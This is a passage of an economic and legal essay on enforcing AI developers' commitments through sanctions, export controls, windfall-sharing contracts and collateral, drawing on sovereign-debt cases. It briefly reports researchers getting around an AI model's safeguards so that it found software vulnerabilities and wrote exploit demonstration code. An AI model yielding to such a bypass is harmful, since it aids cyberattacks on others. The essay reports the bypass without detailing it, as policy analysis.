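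Tomz, whose history of lending stresses reputation, argues instead that governments that used force against defaulters in this period usually had other reasons, such as compensation for citizens harmed in a civil war, and that a default did not by itself make an attack more likely. The two accounts can be reconciled, since foreign control of a customs house could be very effective at extracting payment even if governments rarely imposed it for the bondholders' sake. If so, an investor in 1900 should have asked whether a strong government had its own reason to intervene, and someone relying on a developer's promise should ask the same.

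### What enforcers can withhold from a developer

A large AI developer needs chips, electricity and customers, and governments can interfere with all of them. The table sets out the main levers.

| Lever | Who holds it | How soon it bites | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | US and Taiwanese governments; a few chip companies | Months or years | Stockpiles, smuggling, rented computing power, domestic supply |
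| Machines that make chips | Mainly the Dutch, Japanese and US governments | Years | Machines already installed; new makers elsewhere |
| Power and data-centre permits | Local and national authorities; utilities | At once for new sites, slowly for existing ones | The developer's own power plants; sites in other countries |
| Licences to export models | US Commerce Department, for American developers | Hours or days | Court rulings, published model weights, use inside the firm |
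| Access to large markets | The United States, the European Union, China and other large economies | Days if a government bans a product, years if it has to win in court | Customers who cannot do without the product |

Withholding chips seems to be the strongest sanction because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced chips used for AI, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. But blocking sales of those machines would hurt every TSMC customer, not just the developer that broke its commitment, and the machines already installed would keep working. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. They do not stop an American developer from buying chips for use in the United States, so the US government would need some other legal power to block those purchases.

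A stockpile of chips would also delay the harm from a cut-off. Suppose the developer saves $200 billion a year by withholding what it promised, a cut-off would eventually cost it $300 billion a year, and it discounts the future at 10%. Withholding saves it $2.20 trillion in present value. The cut-off costs it $2.25 trillion if its existing chips protect it for four years, so it does better to pay, but $2.05 trillion if they protect it for five, so it does better to default. A developer with profits of $2 trillion could afford a large reserve, although chips go out of date in storage and the reserve would gradually lose its value compared with rivals' newer chips.

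Refusing permits for power and data centres mostly limits growth. It does not affect sites already running, so it works best on a developer that is still expanding fast. Control over permits is also split among many authorities. A town that turns down a data centre loses the tax revenue, and a town in the next state may welcome the project.

Losing access to a market can hurt a developer of any size, since a larger firm usually has more sales to lose. Fines under the EU's AI Act also grow with the firm, because they can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine exceeds 10% of profits only if profits are less than 30% of turnover, and a developer with a windfall would probably have much higher margins. The fine also applies only to breaches of the Act, so a European regulator could fine a developer for ignoring a safety duty in the law,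 but not for backing out of a promised donation.

Export controls on models take effect fastest, and they can cut off foreign nationals inside the United States as well as customers abroad. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Export controls would also do little to a developer that let only its American staff use its best model.

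### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could restrict access to AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply by disabling both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

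According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

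Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that other departments had not reviewed it because the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

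The two sides settled in less than three weeks. On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, share information about misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

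At the time, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's private-market valuation at roughly $1 trillion. Even so, the company withdrew its newest products within hours of receiving a letter, while saying publicly that the letter was a mistake. Developers could therefore still be made to comply in the summer of 2026, though that may change.

The settlement also looks much like the bargaining in Bulow and Rogoff's model. The sanction hurt both sides, and they agreed to end it in return for concessions that hurt Anthropic far less than losing the models would have. The government had reasons to settle. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, argued that the restriction was hard to sustain while customers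 could get similar capabilities elsewhere. A ban on a developer with no close rival would not have that problem, but it would hurt customers more, and the government would probably be under more pressure to lift it.

However, the dispute was about who controls the release of models. Anthropic had not refused to pay anyone or broken a promise to the government, and it made its concessions mostly to the government. Export controls are justified by national security, which a failure to fund a charity is unlikely to threaten. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits for AI models without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. So the case is good evidence that the US government can hurt a developer, but it gives very little reason to think the government would do so for the people the developer had promised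 to help.

The threat may have affected other firms. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to launch them broadly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model. OpenAI was already consulting the government and might have agreed anyway, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

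### Joining, complying and cheating

A developer will care about a penalty only if enforcers are likely to catch it cheating and unlikely to punish it when it hasn't. Suppose a group of governments offers developers an agreement. Any developer that joins gets benefits worth b, such as easier access to chips and markets, and accepts safety limits that cost c to observe. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability p and wrongly convict a developer that complied with probability w. Either way the penalty is L. The developer has three choices:

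| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 |
| Join and comply | b − c − wL |
| Join and cheat | b − pL |

A developer does better by complying than by cheating if (p − w)L ≥ c, and better than by staying out if wL ≤ b − c. The penalty L therefore has to be at least c/(p − w), or developers will cheat, and at most (b − c)/w, or honest developers won't risk joining.

Take the earlier safety limit, which cost the developer $10 billion to observe, and suppose that joining is worth $15 billion.

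| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of a wrongful penalty | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest developer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | $50bn | $100bn |
| 25% | 10% | $67bn | $50bn |
| 50% | 10% | $25bn | $50bn |

With a 25% chance of detection and a 10% chance of error, no penalty gets the developer to join and comply. If the penalty is below $60 billion, the developer joins and cheats, and if it is higher, the developer stays out. Doubling the chance of detection allows a fairly small penalty to work. Governments that want to enforce safety promises may therefore gain more from improving inspections than from threatening larger penalties.

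A government could make the agreement compulsory, so that no developer could stay out. This would remove the upper limit on L, but p would still have to exceed w. If officials punish developers for reasons unrelated to compliance, p and w are equal, and a developer gains nothing by complying, however large the penalty.

Some critics thought the June controls were of this kind. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model and were continuing a feud with Anthropic over military use. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action might have been legitimate, but warned that a president could use the same power to hold back one company and favour its competitor. Such suspicions are hard to settle because the government refuses to publish its rules, which also means developers can't be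 sure that following them will protect them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, pointed out that the government's framework for reviewing frontier models was still secret in October.

Detection was easy in June because Anthropic had put Fable 5 on sale, so Amazon's researchers could test it. They could not have tested a model that Anthropic had secretly trained beyond an agreed limit and kept in-house. Detecting such a model would require inspectors with access to data centres and training records, and enough staff to understand them. Kessler's bureau was asking for $301 million a year, up from $122 million, to enforce all American export controls.

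### Keeping enforcers together

Several governments may have to act together before a developer loses more than it gains by breaking its promise. Suppose it owes $200 billion a year, and five governments can each cost it $60 billion a year. Together they can cost it $300 billion, which is more than enough to make it pay (leaving aside the bargaining discount). If two stay out, the other three can cost it only $180 billion. The developer could pay each of the two $5 billion a year to do nothing and still be $10 billion better off than if it kept its promise. If the promised money was going to people in other countries, the two governments would be better off as well.

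A government that imposes sanctions has to explain to its own businesses why they have lost access to the best models, and the developer might build its next data centre in a country that did not join the sanctions.

Banks that lent to governments had a partial answer to this problem. Bulow and Rogoff note that lending syndicates usually included banks from all of a country's main trading partners. Under their contracts, a default on one bank counted as a default on all of them, and the banks had to share equally whatever any of them recovered. If the five governments agreed to share in the same way, one that took $5 billion from the developer would keep only $1 billion. But while a bank that broke a sharing clause could expect the others to sue, a government could disguise the payment as an investment or a discount on AI services, and the others might have no court to go to.

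## Contracts that pay after a boom and the courts behind them

Before a government punishes a developer for keeping money it promised to share, someone has to establish how much the developer owes and to whom. A contract can specify both years in advance and give a named party the right to sue. It has to pay a lot after a boom to be useful, while costing the developer very little in ordinary times so that it is worth signing. AI researchers have drafted such a contract for developers, and governments have issued securities that work in much the same way.

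### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known draft of such a contract. By signing it, a firm promises to donate part of its annual pre-tax profits. The rate depends on how large those profits are compared with gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The rates below are illustrative.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the firm donates |
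|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above 1% of world output as a windfall, and found no company in history that had earned that much. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output.

The brackets work like those of an income tax. In the paper's example, a firm earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. The firm always keeps more by earning more, and the 1% bracket lets it practice paying small sums before it owes large ones.

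If world output is $120 trillion, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections would owe nothing under the clause on profits of $20 billion, $0.8 billion on $200 billion, and $171 billion on $2 trillion. If defaulting costs it $30 billion, it would keep paying until its profits reach about $1.3 trillion, compared with $300 billion under a flat 10% promise. The brackets delay the default, but the developer still defaults soon after its profits enter the range the clause was written for.

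The donations go to a distributor, which can sue the firm because it is a party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues describe three kinds of distributor: a fund whose experts make grants to improve global welfare, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and an organization that finances teams applying AI to development goals. In the 2060 example, the trust would have about $49 a year for each of ten billion people. Usually only state attorneys general can monitor and sue a charity's managers, and they have little incentive to do so, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the charity's charter also give an outside party that right. This would protect money the charity has already received, but wouldn't help it collect from the firm.

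### Whether directors may sign

Directors of a Delaware company have to act in its best interests, and giving away $488 billion a year seems unlikely to qualify. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the payments are worth $65 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of about $650 million. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million in the same dollars. In return for the promise, the firm might get goodwill from its staff, customers and governments.

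They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, then worth about $100 million, granted Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been an absurd amount to pay the head of such a small company, but the options were worth far less at the time.

Shareholders would also have to object early. Delaware courts would probably reject a challenge brought more than three years after signing, by analogy with the usual time limit. Even if a later challenge succeeded on the merits, a judge would be reluctant to take away the rights of a distributor that had done nothing wrong.

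The defence depends on a windfall being unlikely. If the same payments had a 20% chance of starting in ten years, their expected cost at signing would be about $340 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that imminent windfall profits would change the legal answer, and that a firm with a clear prospect of them is less likely to sign anyway. As public benefit corporations, OpenAI and Anthropic have somewhat more freedom. But a board that wants to use this defence should sign while the expected cost still looks low.

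### Racing for a prize that the winner must share

A clause binds only the firms that sign it, so Bova and colleagues asked whether firms racing to build transformative AI would want to sign one. In their model, which extends an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each firm has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much firms mind a rival winning.

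When the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second firm, or full safety if Δ is at least e. A small lead or a bitter rivalry therefore makes for a dangerous race.

Under the clause, the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Every firm, winner or loser, values the donated part at 1 − w times its size, so w measures how much firms mind the money going to good causes. Since losing now matters less, the clause has the same effect on safety as multiplying e by

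(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

Suppose there are two firms, with a lead of 0.2, e at 0.5 and w at 0.2.

| Share pledged (τ) | Winner's safety | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The winner gives away most of the prize and is still better off, because without the clause it would probably have caused a disaster. Bova and colleagues found that firms gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. In their main example, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead would pledge the entire prize if w is at most about 0.4. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can benefit while its rivals bear the cost.

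They also concluded that firms would rarely wish to withdraw after learning where they stood in the race, because the range of clauses firms would accept is often wider after they learn their position than before. But a firm with a large enough lead would choose full safety without any clause, so the clause only leaves it worse off. In their main example, where e is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the leader has a lead that large in 56% of races. The conclusion therefore holds much better for firms that are behind or narrowly ahead than for a clear leader, which is the firm most likely to owe the money.

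In the model, firms can withdraw only before the race ends. In the last row of the table, the winner gets 0.87 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't, and by then the disaster can no longer happen. Bova and colleagues assume that it pays, though they acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings.

Doubts about payment would make the race more dangerous. If every firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the winner will pay, a 65% pledge has the same effect as a 33% pledge, and safety falls from 100% to 55%. The assumption that the winner will pay also matters in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of rivals deciding when to deploy an AI system that might be misaligned. If they will share the prize equally, neither has a reason to deploy early to beat the other. The paper suggests a windfall clause as a way to guarantee the second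 firm a payoff, although O'Keefe and colleagues' version would pay the public rather than the losing firm.

### What a court could award

John Bridge, then a law student, examined the clause under English law in *England & Wales & Windfalls*. He concluded that directors could sign it, but that it might be unenforceable in practice because the distributor would have no valuable remedy for a breach.

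A developer that had earned the profits and refused to donate would be fairly easy to sue, since anyone with its accounts could work out the debt. A breach that came before the profits would be harder to deal with. Suppose a developer's managers believe that one division will soon produce a windfall. They sell the division to a company that never signed the clause, take payment in that company's shares, and pass those shares to the developer's shareholders. The buyer then earns the windfall and has no obligation to donate any of it.

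The distributor could ask for damages, which are meant to put it where it would have been if the developer had kept the contract. English courts award them only for losses that both sides could have seen were "not unlikely" when they signed. Judges can put a value on a lost chance unless they consider it mere speculation. Suppose the managers privately see an 80% chance of a windfall, and the donations would then be worth $1 trillion. The distributor's expected loss is $800 billion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $10 billion, and one who thought the whole idea speculative would award nothing. Either way, the sale is worth it. Lawyers call it efficient breach when breaking a contract and paying damages costs less than keeping it.

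O'Keefe and colleagues considered such a sale and thought it would not help shareholders, because the developer should demand the division's full value and the price would count towards its profits. But if only insiders know what the division is worth, the company can underprice it at $50 billion, keep its profits far below the threshold, and let its shareholders collect the rest of the value through their new shares.

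Instead of awarding damages, a court can order specific performance, which means doing what the contract requires. English courts usually refuse to order it when they think money would be an adequate remedy, as seems to be the case when the broken promise was to pay money. They also refuse it to a party that gave nothing in return for the promise, or when it would force the developer to break a contract with an innocent buyer. The developer may therefore also remove the best remedy by selling the division.

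Judges may be less sceptical now than when Bridge was writing. Anthropic, worth about $1.4 trillion at its offer price, would find it awkward to tell a court that very large profits were a fantasy. But the clause applies only if *annual* profits exceed 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion, which is nearly as much as the company was worth.

Several changes to the contract might help, though none is reliable.

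| Proposed fix | Weak point |
|---|---|
| A panel of experts, chosen in advance, decides the damages | The developer will want sceptics on the panel, and knows more about its own models than they do |
| Both sides declare in the contract that a windfall is not mere speculation | A court may strike this out as a penalty, since the damages could be colossal |
| The distributor gives the developer something in return | A court may then order performance, but can still refuse |
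| The contract names performance as the main remedy | Judges dislike attempts to limit their discretion |
| The developer promises a special class of shares instead of cash | It may need its shareholders' consent to issue them |
| The developer must give notice before it sells or licenses its AI systems | It can transfer the rights in an instant and say nothing |
| Both sides promise to act in good faith | English courts tend to read such promises narrowly |

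If many developers signed these agreements and publicly urged others to follow, the British competition authority might decide that they had coordinated to restrict competition. The agreements would then be void, which a developer facing a large payment might welcome. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers such a decision unlikely and suggests asking the authority for an opinion beforehand.

American law is probably more favourable. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American courts have traditionally enforced charitable pledges, and that the duty to perform a contract in good faith could bar some attempts at evasion. But in a shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) conceded that the clause alone probably could not stop a firm from flouting its obligations.

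Damages are close to useless for enforcing a safety promise. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, the other side has lost no money, so a court would award a token sum. If something goes catastrophically wrong, there may be nobody to sue. To enforce the promise, a court would have to order the developer to run the test or stop the training, and the other side would have to learn of the breach in time to ask for the order.

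### Argentina's growth securities

Governments have issued securities that pay only when their economies do well. Argentina included them when it restructured its defaulted debt in 2005, to partly compensate creditors for their losses. The securities paid for any year in which output was above a projected path and had grown faster than that path. Holders would then share 5% of the excess, up to a total of 48 cents per dollar of face value.

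Argentina both owed the payments and measured the growth that triggered them. In 2014 its statistics office replaced a series based on 1993 prices with one based on 2004 prices. Earlier official estimates of growth in 2013 had been close to 5%, but growth was about 3.0% under the new series, slightly less than the roughly 3.2% required for a payment. The government announced that it owed nothing for that year.

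Four funds that held the securities in euros sued in London and won in 2023. The contract set out how to adjust the projected path if the statistics office changed its base year, and the judge held that growth had passed the threshold once the adjustment was done properly. Argentina owed holders of the euro securities about €1.3 billion in total, plus interest. It had to deposit more than €300 million before it could appeal, and by late 2024 it had run out of appeals. A New York judge dismissed a similar case over the dollar securities in 2024 because the holders had not followed the contract's procedure for suing.

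*Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza, 2026) reported in June that the London judgment was final and that Argentina faced new claims. In July, Sebastián Maril, an analyst who follows these lawsuits, said in Noticias y Protagonistas' *Sebastián Maril* (2026) that the judgment was no longer a legal problem but a debt Argentina had to finance. The original payment would have been due in December 2014.

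The holders won because the contract covered a change of base year. If it had only referred to growth "as published by the statistics office", they would have had to prove that the office acted in bad faith. That would have been much harder, though perhaps possible, since the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 for the poor quality of its statistics.

### Ukraine's warrants

Ukraine issued similar securities, called GDP warrants, in 2015, when its creditors accepted a 20% cut in what it owed them. If output was above $125.4 billion and growth passed 3%, the holders would receive 15% of the value of growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of any growth above that. In a year of 6% growth, they would receive 0.95% of output. Payments could not exceed 1% of output before 2026, but had no limit after that.

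Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 shrank Ukraine's economy by almost 29%. The economy grew by 5.3% the next year but was still about a quarter smaller than before the invasion. But the warrants' payment formula compared each year's output only with the previous year's, and the output threshold was too low to prevent a payment, so Ukraine owed about $665 million for that year's growth. It did not pay when the money fell due in June 2025. That December, the holders agreed to exchange warrants with a face value of $2.6 billion for about $3.5 billion of ordinary bonds.

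The holders knew that Ukraine had good reason not to pay during the war. Ukraine also had a strong reason to replace the warrants before reconstruction began, because uncapped payments over several years of fast growth could have been extremely expensive. The holders exchanged their claim on the boom for a fixed sum, and the OpenAI Foundation similarly exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for shares. A promise with no upper limit gives the debtor a reason to renegotiate just before the promise becomes valuable.

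### Who controls the measured profit

A government can revise its growth figures, but it is very unlikely to shrink its economy to avoid a payment, whereas a developer can reduce its profits on purpose and keep most of the benefit.

The developer with $2 trillion of profits owes $171 billion under the clause. If it spends another $800 billion on research and training and deducts all of it immediately, its profits fall to $1.2 trillion and it owes only $10.8 billion. It avoids $160 billion of donations and owns better models. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a badly designed clause could encourage such unnecessary spending, but even under their own rates, every $100 of deductible spending in the 20% bracket saves $20 in donations. A developer could also use its best model only to run its own businesses and delay the profits for years, or sell services cheaply to a company that its shareholders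 own.

The payment also depends on world output. If AI doubled world output to $240 trillion, a profit of $2 trillion would no longer count as a windfall, and the developer would owe $17.6 billion instead of $171 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted the payment to depend on a firm's size relative to the economy. But someone who has lost a job to AI might not see why the developer should owe less because the boom was larger.

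The contract could close some of these gaps. O'Keefe and colleagues propose counting the profits of a firm and all its subsidiaries together, and taking the figure for world output from a body such as the World Bank. They also suggest using the firm's market value instead of its profits, because managers can't easily lower it without angering shareholders, although the firm might then owe money in a year without profits. In light of the Argentine case, the contract could also include rules for changes in accounting methods and let an outsider apply them. An outside auditor would still depend on the developer's records, and on a regulator able to punish the developer for falsifying them.

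### Suing a government that will not pay

Winning a case against a government is often easier than collecting the money. Weidemaier and Gulati's *Sovereign Debt and the "Contracts Matter" Hypothesis* describes the default rule in the United States, which lets a creditor seize a foreign state's property only if the state uses it for the commercial activity behind the claim. Almost no property qualifies when that activity is borrowing. Many bonds therefore include a waiver that lets creditors seize the state's other commercial property in the country. Even with a waiver, a judgment is useful mainly for disrupting the state's trade and borrowing abroad.

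Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein documented an increase in creditor lawsuits against governments, which suggests that creditors find suing worthwhile. They also found that lawsuits in the United States and Britain interfere with a government's access to foreign capital markets, because creditors can try to seize the money it raises there. They call this a financial embargo.

The most effective embargo came from NML Capital, a fund controlled by the investment firm Elliott Management. It held Argentine bonds from before the 2001 default and refused Argentina's offers to exchange them in 2005 and 2010, which holders of about 93% of the debt accepted. NML won judgments in New York but could find little to seize. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval ship, which an international tribunal ordered released about ten weeks later.

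NML then relied on a clause in its bonds that promised them equal rank with Argentina's other debts. Judge Thomas Griesa ruled that Argentina had broken this promise, and that whenever it paid the holders of the new bonds, it also had to pay NML and its fellow plaintiffs in full, a total of $1.33 billion. He also barred banks and clearing systems from helping Argentina pay one group without the other.

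The order took effect in June 2014, after the Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina sent $539 million to the Bank of New York Mellon for the holders of the new bonds, but the bank could not pass it on. By the end of July Argentina had defaulted on bonds that it was able and willing to pay. It held out until voters elected a new government, which agreed in 2016 to pay the four largest plaintiffs $4.65 billion, about three quarters of their full claims, so that Argentina could borrow abroad again.

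Elliott had used a similar method against Peru in 2000. A Belgian court stopped the clearing system Euroclear from passing on Peru's interest payments, and Peru settled within days. Such orders are still rare. In 2016 Griesa himself held that a government does not break the equal-rank clause merely by paying some creditors but not others.

Courts have recently ruled both for and against Argentina. *Tras 25 años, la Argentina cerró el último capítulo del default* (Diamante, 2026) reported that Argentina's congress had approved $171 million for the last two funds suing over the 2001 default, 30% to 35% less than the courts had awarded them. By the end of July, the funds had confirmed to the New York court that they had been paid (Cascallares, 2026, *Chau a dos litigios del default de 2001*). Also in July, an appeals court in Washington upheld the recognition of a $391 million award against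 Argentina for expropriating an airline (MercoPress, 2026, *US court upholds $390 million judgment against Argentina over Aerolíneas*).

In 2023 Judge Loretta Preska ordered Argentina to pay a much larger sum, more than $16 billion, over its expropriation of the oil company YPF. She has since vacated that judgment and closed the case in her court, and the firm that financed the lawsuit asked the Supreme Court in early October to review the case (MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026)). Separately, the Supreme Court refused to hear bondholders who wanted to revive claims of over $30 million, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Consider $30M Argentine Bondholder Claim*.

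These cases show that courts can get money from an unwilling government, but that it can take decades and end in a settlement for less than the full claim. The lawsuits worked best when Argentina wanted to borrow abroad again. A developer that finances itself does not have that reason to settle.

### Which powers need a state stronger than the developer

Today a court could do far more to a developer than to Argentina. It could freeze the developer's bank accounts, seize its buildings and data centres, and jail executives who defied its orders. These powers depend on officials who can enter a building and on a government that will support them.

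NML's injunction instead worked through the Bank of New York Mellon, which obeyed because it could not otherwise operate in New York. Judge Griesa couldn't make Argentina itself obey, and for nearly two years it didn't. This kind of order therefore requires a state stronger than the bank and a debtor that can't manage without the bank.

| What a court can do | What it depends on | Would it still work on a developer stronger than its government? |
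|---|---|---|
| Rule that the developer broke its promise | Evidence and an independent judge | Yes, but the ruling would only hurt its reputation |
| Seize its accounts, buildings and data centres at home | Officials who can use force | No |
| Make it hand over its accounts and technical records | Penalties for refusing | Only if insiders or auditors cooperate |
| Seize its assets abroad | A foreign government that is stronger where the assets are | Possibly |
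| Stop banks from handling its payments | Control over the banks, and a developer that needs them | Possibly |
| Stop a buyer from using models the developer sold to evade the contract | Control over the buyer | Possibly, if the buyer is weaker and did not act in good faith |

A developer with $2 trillion of profits would still need banks to pay chipmakers, electricity companies and staff, and to pay the dividends its shareholders expect. If losing access to banks cost it $200 billion a year, it would do better to pay the $171 billion it owes, but not if it could move most of its payments to banks in a friendly country and lose only $50 billion. The contract could increase the pressure to pay by forbidding dividends and share buybacks until the developer has paid the distributor, and by making the bank that handles those shareholder payments a party to the agreement.

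The government might also intervene on the developer's side. In 2012 the US government supported Argentina's position on the equal-rank clause, and the courts still ruled for NML. But the US government had little at stake in that case compared with a government whose army, hospitals and tax revenue depend on one developer. Such a government could ask its legislature to change the law, as governments have often done for their own debts.

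Even if the courts stayed independent, the developer might have much better AI than the distributor's lawyers had. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract should entitle the distributor to any AI system that would give the developer an advantage in litigation. But the developer would have to hand over the system during a lawsuit it wanted to win, and the distributor might not know whether the developer had kept a better one.

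## Collateral and assets handed over in advance

A creditor who wins in court still has to find something to seize. With collateral, the two sides choose the asset in advance, and the creditor keeps it if the debtor breaks the promise. Losing the asset raises L, the debtor's loss from default, by what the asset is worth to the debtor, but the creditor gains only what it is worth to the creditor, which may be much less.

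A mortgage works because a state will evict a homeowner who stops paying. But if a government pledges a port on its own coast, the creditor would need that government's own courts and police to take possession. Bulow and Rogoff therefore called the assets that creditors could seize after a sovereign default "generally negligible". A developer's data centres would be no better as security if the developer became too powerful for the state to seize them.

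### Collateral and hostages

In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) compared business collateral to the hostages that rulers once exchanged. In his model, a hostage is worth h to the side that gives it and αh to the side that holds it, where α is between 0 and 1. Cash has an α of 1. A king's child might have an α near 0, because losing the child would devastate the king without making the holder any richer.

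A numerical version of the model, which Williamson (1985) restated in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, shows why α matters. A supplier spends $10 on a specialised tool before knowing whether its customer will go through with an order, and then $30 to make the product. The customer can resell the product for between $0 and $100, with every price equally likely, and can cancel once it learns the resale price. The supplier charges just enough to break even on average.

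| What the customer hands over | Supplier's price | Customer cancels if the resale price is below | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $50 | $12.50 |
| Something worth $10 to both sides | $40 | $30 | $14.50 |
| Something worth $10 to the customer alone | $45.50 | $35.50 | $10.80 |

The customer does best by posting $10 in cash. It then cancels only when the product would sell for less than it costs to make, and the supplier can charge less because it keeps the cash if the customer cancels. An asset that only the customer values also discourages cancellation, but it doesn't pay for the tool, and its value is wasted whenever the customer cancels. In this example, offering such an asset leaves the customer worse off than offering nothing.

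One drawback of cash is that the holder may look for an excuse to keep it, for instance by provoking a breach or relying on a technicality. If a king loves two daughters equally and has to hand one over just to show good faith, Williamson advises sending the one the holder would less like to keep.

An asset that is worthless to its holder creates the opposite problem, because the holder may sell it back cheaply. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion and has handed over an asset worth $30 billion to the developer and nothing to the holder. The developer defaults and offers to buy the asset back. If they split the difference, the developer pays $15 billion, which is $5 billion less than it owed. This would not work with $30 billion of cash, because no sensible holder would return it for less. Collateral that is worthless to its holder is therefore much more useful if the holder has no authority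 to bargain over it.

### Accounts the borrower does not control

Chinese state-owned lenders have found a way to take good collateral from governments. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 620 secured loans to public borrowers in 57 developing and emerging economies between 2000 and 2021. The loans came to $418 billion in 2021 dollars, or 46% of these lenders' total lending to such borrowers. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted a loan as secured only if they found documents showing that it was.

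Bank accounts backed 84% of the secured lending. Land and buildings backed only 5%, although several presidents and prime ministers have warned that China would take ports or other infrastructure from countries that failed to pay. In a typical arrangement, a government borrows from a Chinese state bank, and its national oil company signs a long contract to sell oil to a Chinese state-owned importer. The importer pays for the oil into an account that the lender controls. The lender can take what it is owed from this account without going to court, and the borrower can withdraw money only under agreed conditions.

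Gelpern and colleagues could locate the accounts for 306 of the loans. In 79% of these, the account was at a bank in China, and in 74% the bank was also the lender. Many contracts also require a minimum balance. Equatorial Guinea, for example, has to keep an amount equal to at least 30% of its outstanding debt to China Eximbank in one account and the next six-monthly payment in another.

Across 14 countries with available figures, these balances averaged 24% of a year's payments on public external debt, or about three months' worth. That is a lot of money for a poor country to leave abroad, but much less than the debt itself. Much of the lender's protection comes from controlling the proceeds of the next shipment, so a government that wanted to default would have to find another buyer for its oil as well as give up the balance.

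This hurts the borrower in several ways. If a government keeps $500 million in an account that earns 1% while it borrows elsewhere at 8%, the account costs it $35 million a year, and the government can't use the money in an emergency. Nearly half of the secured lending shares collateral with other loans, so a country's export revenue can stay committed for 15 or 20 years, until it repays the last loan. Most of the collateral is also unrelated to the project the loan funds, so the lender has less reason to check that the project is worth building.

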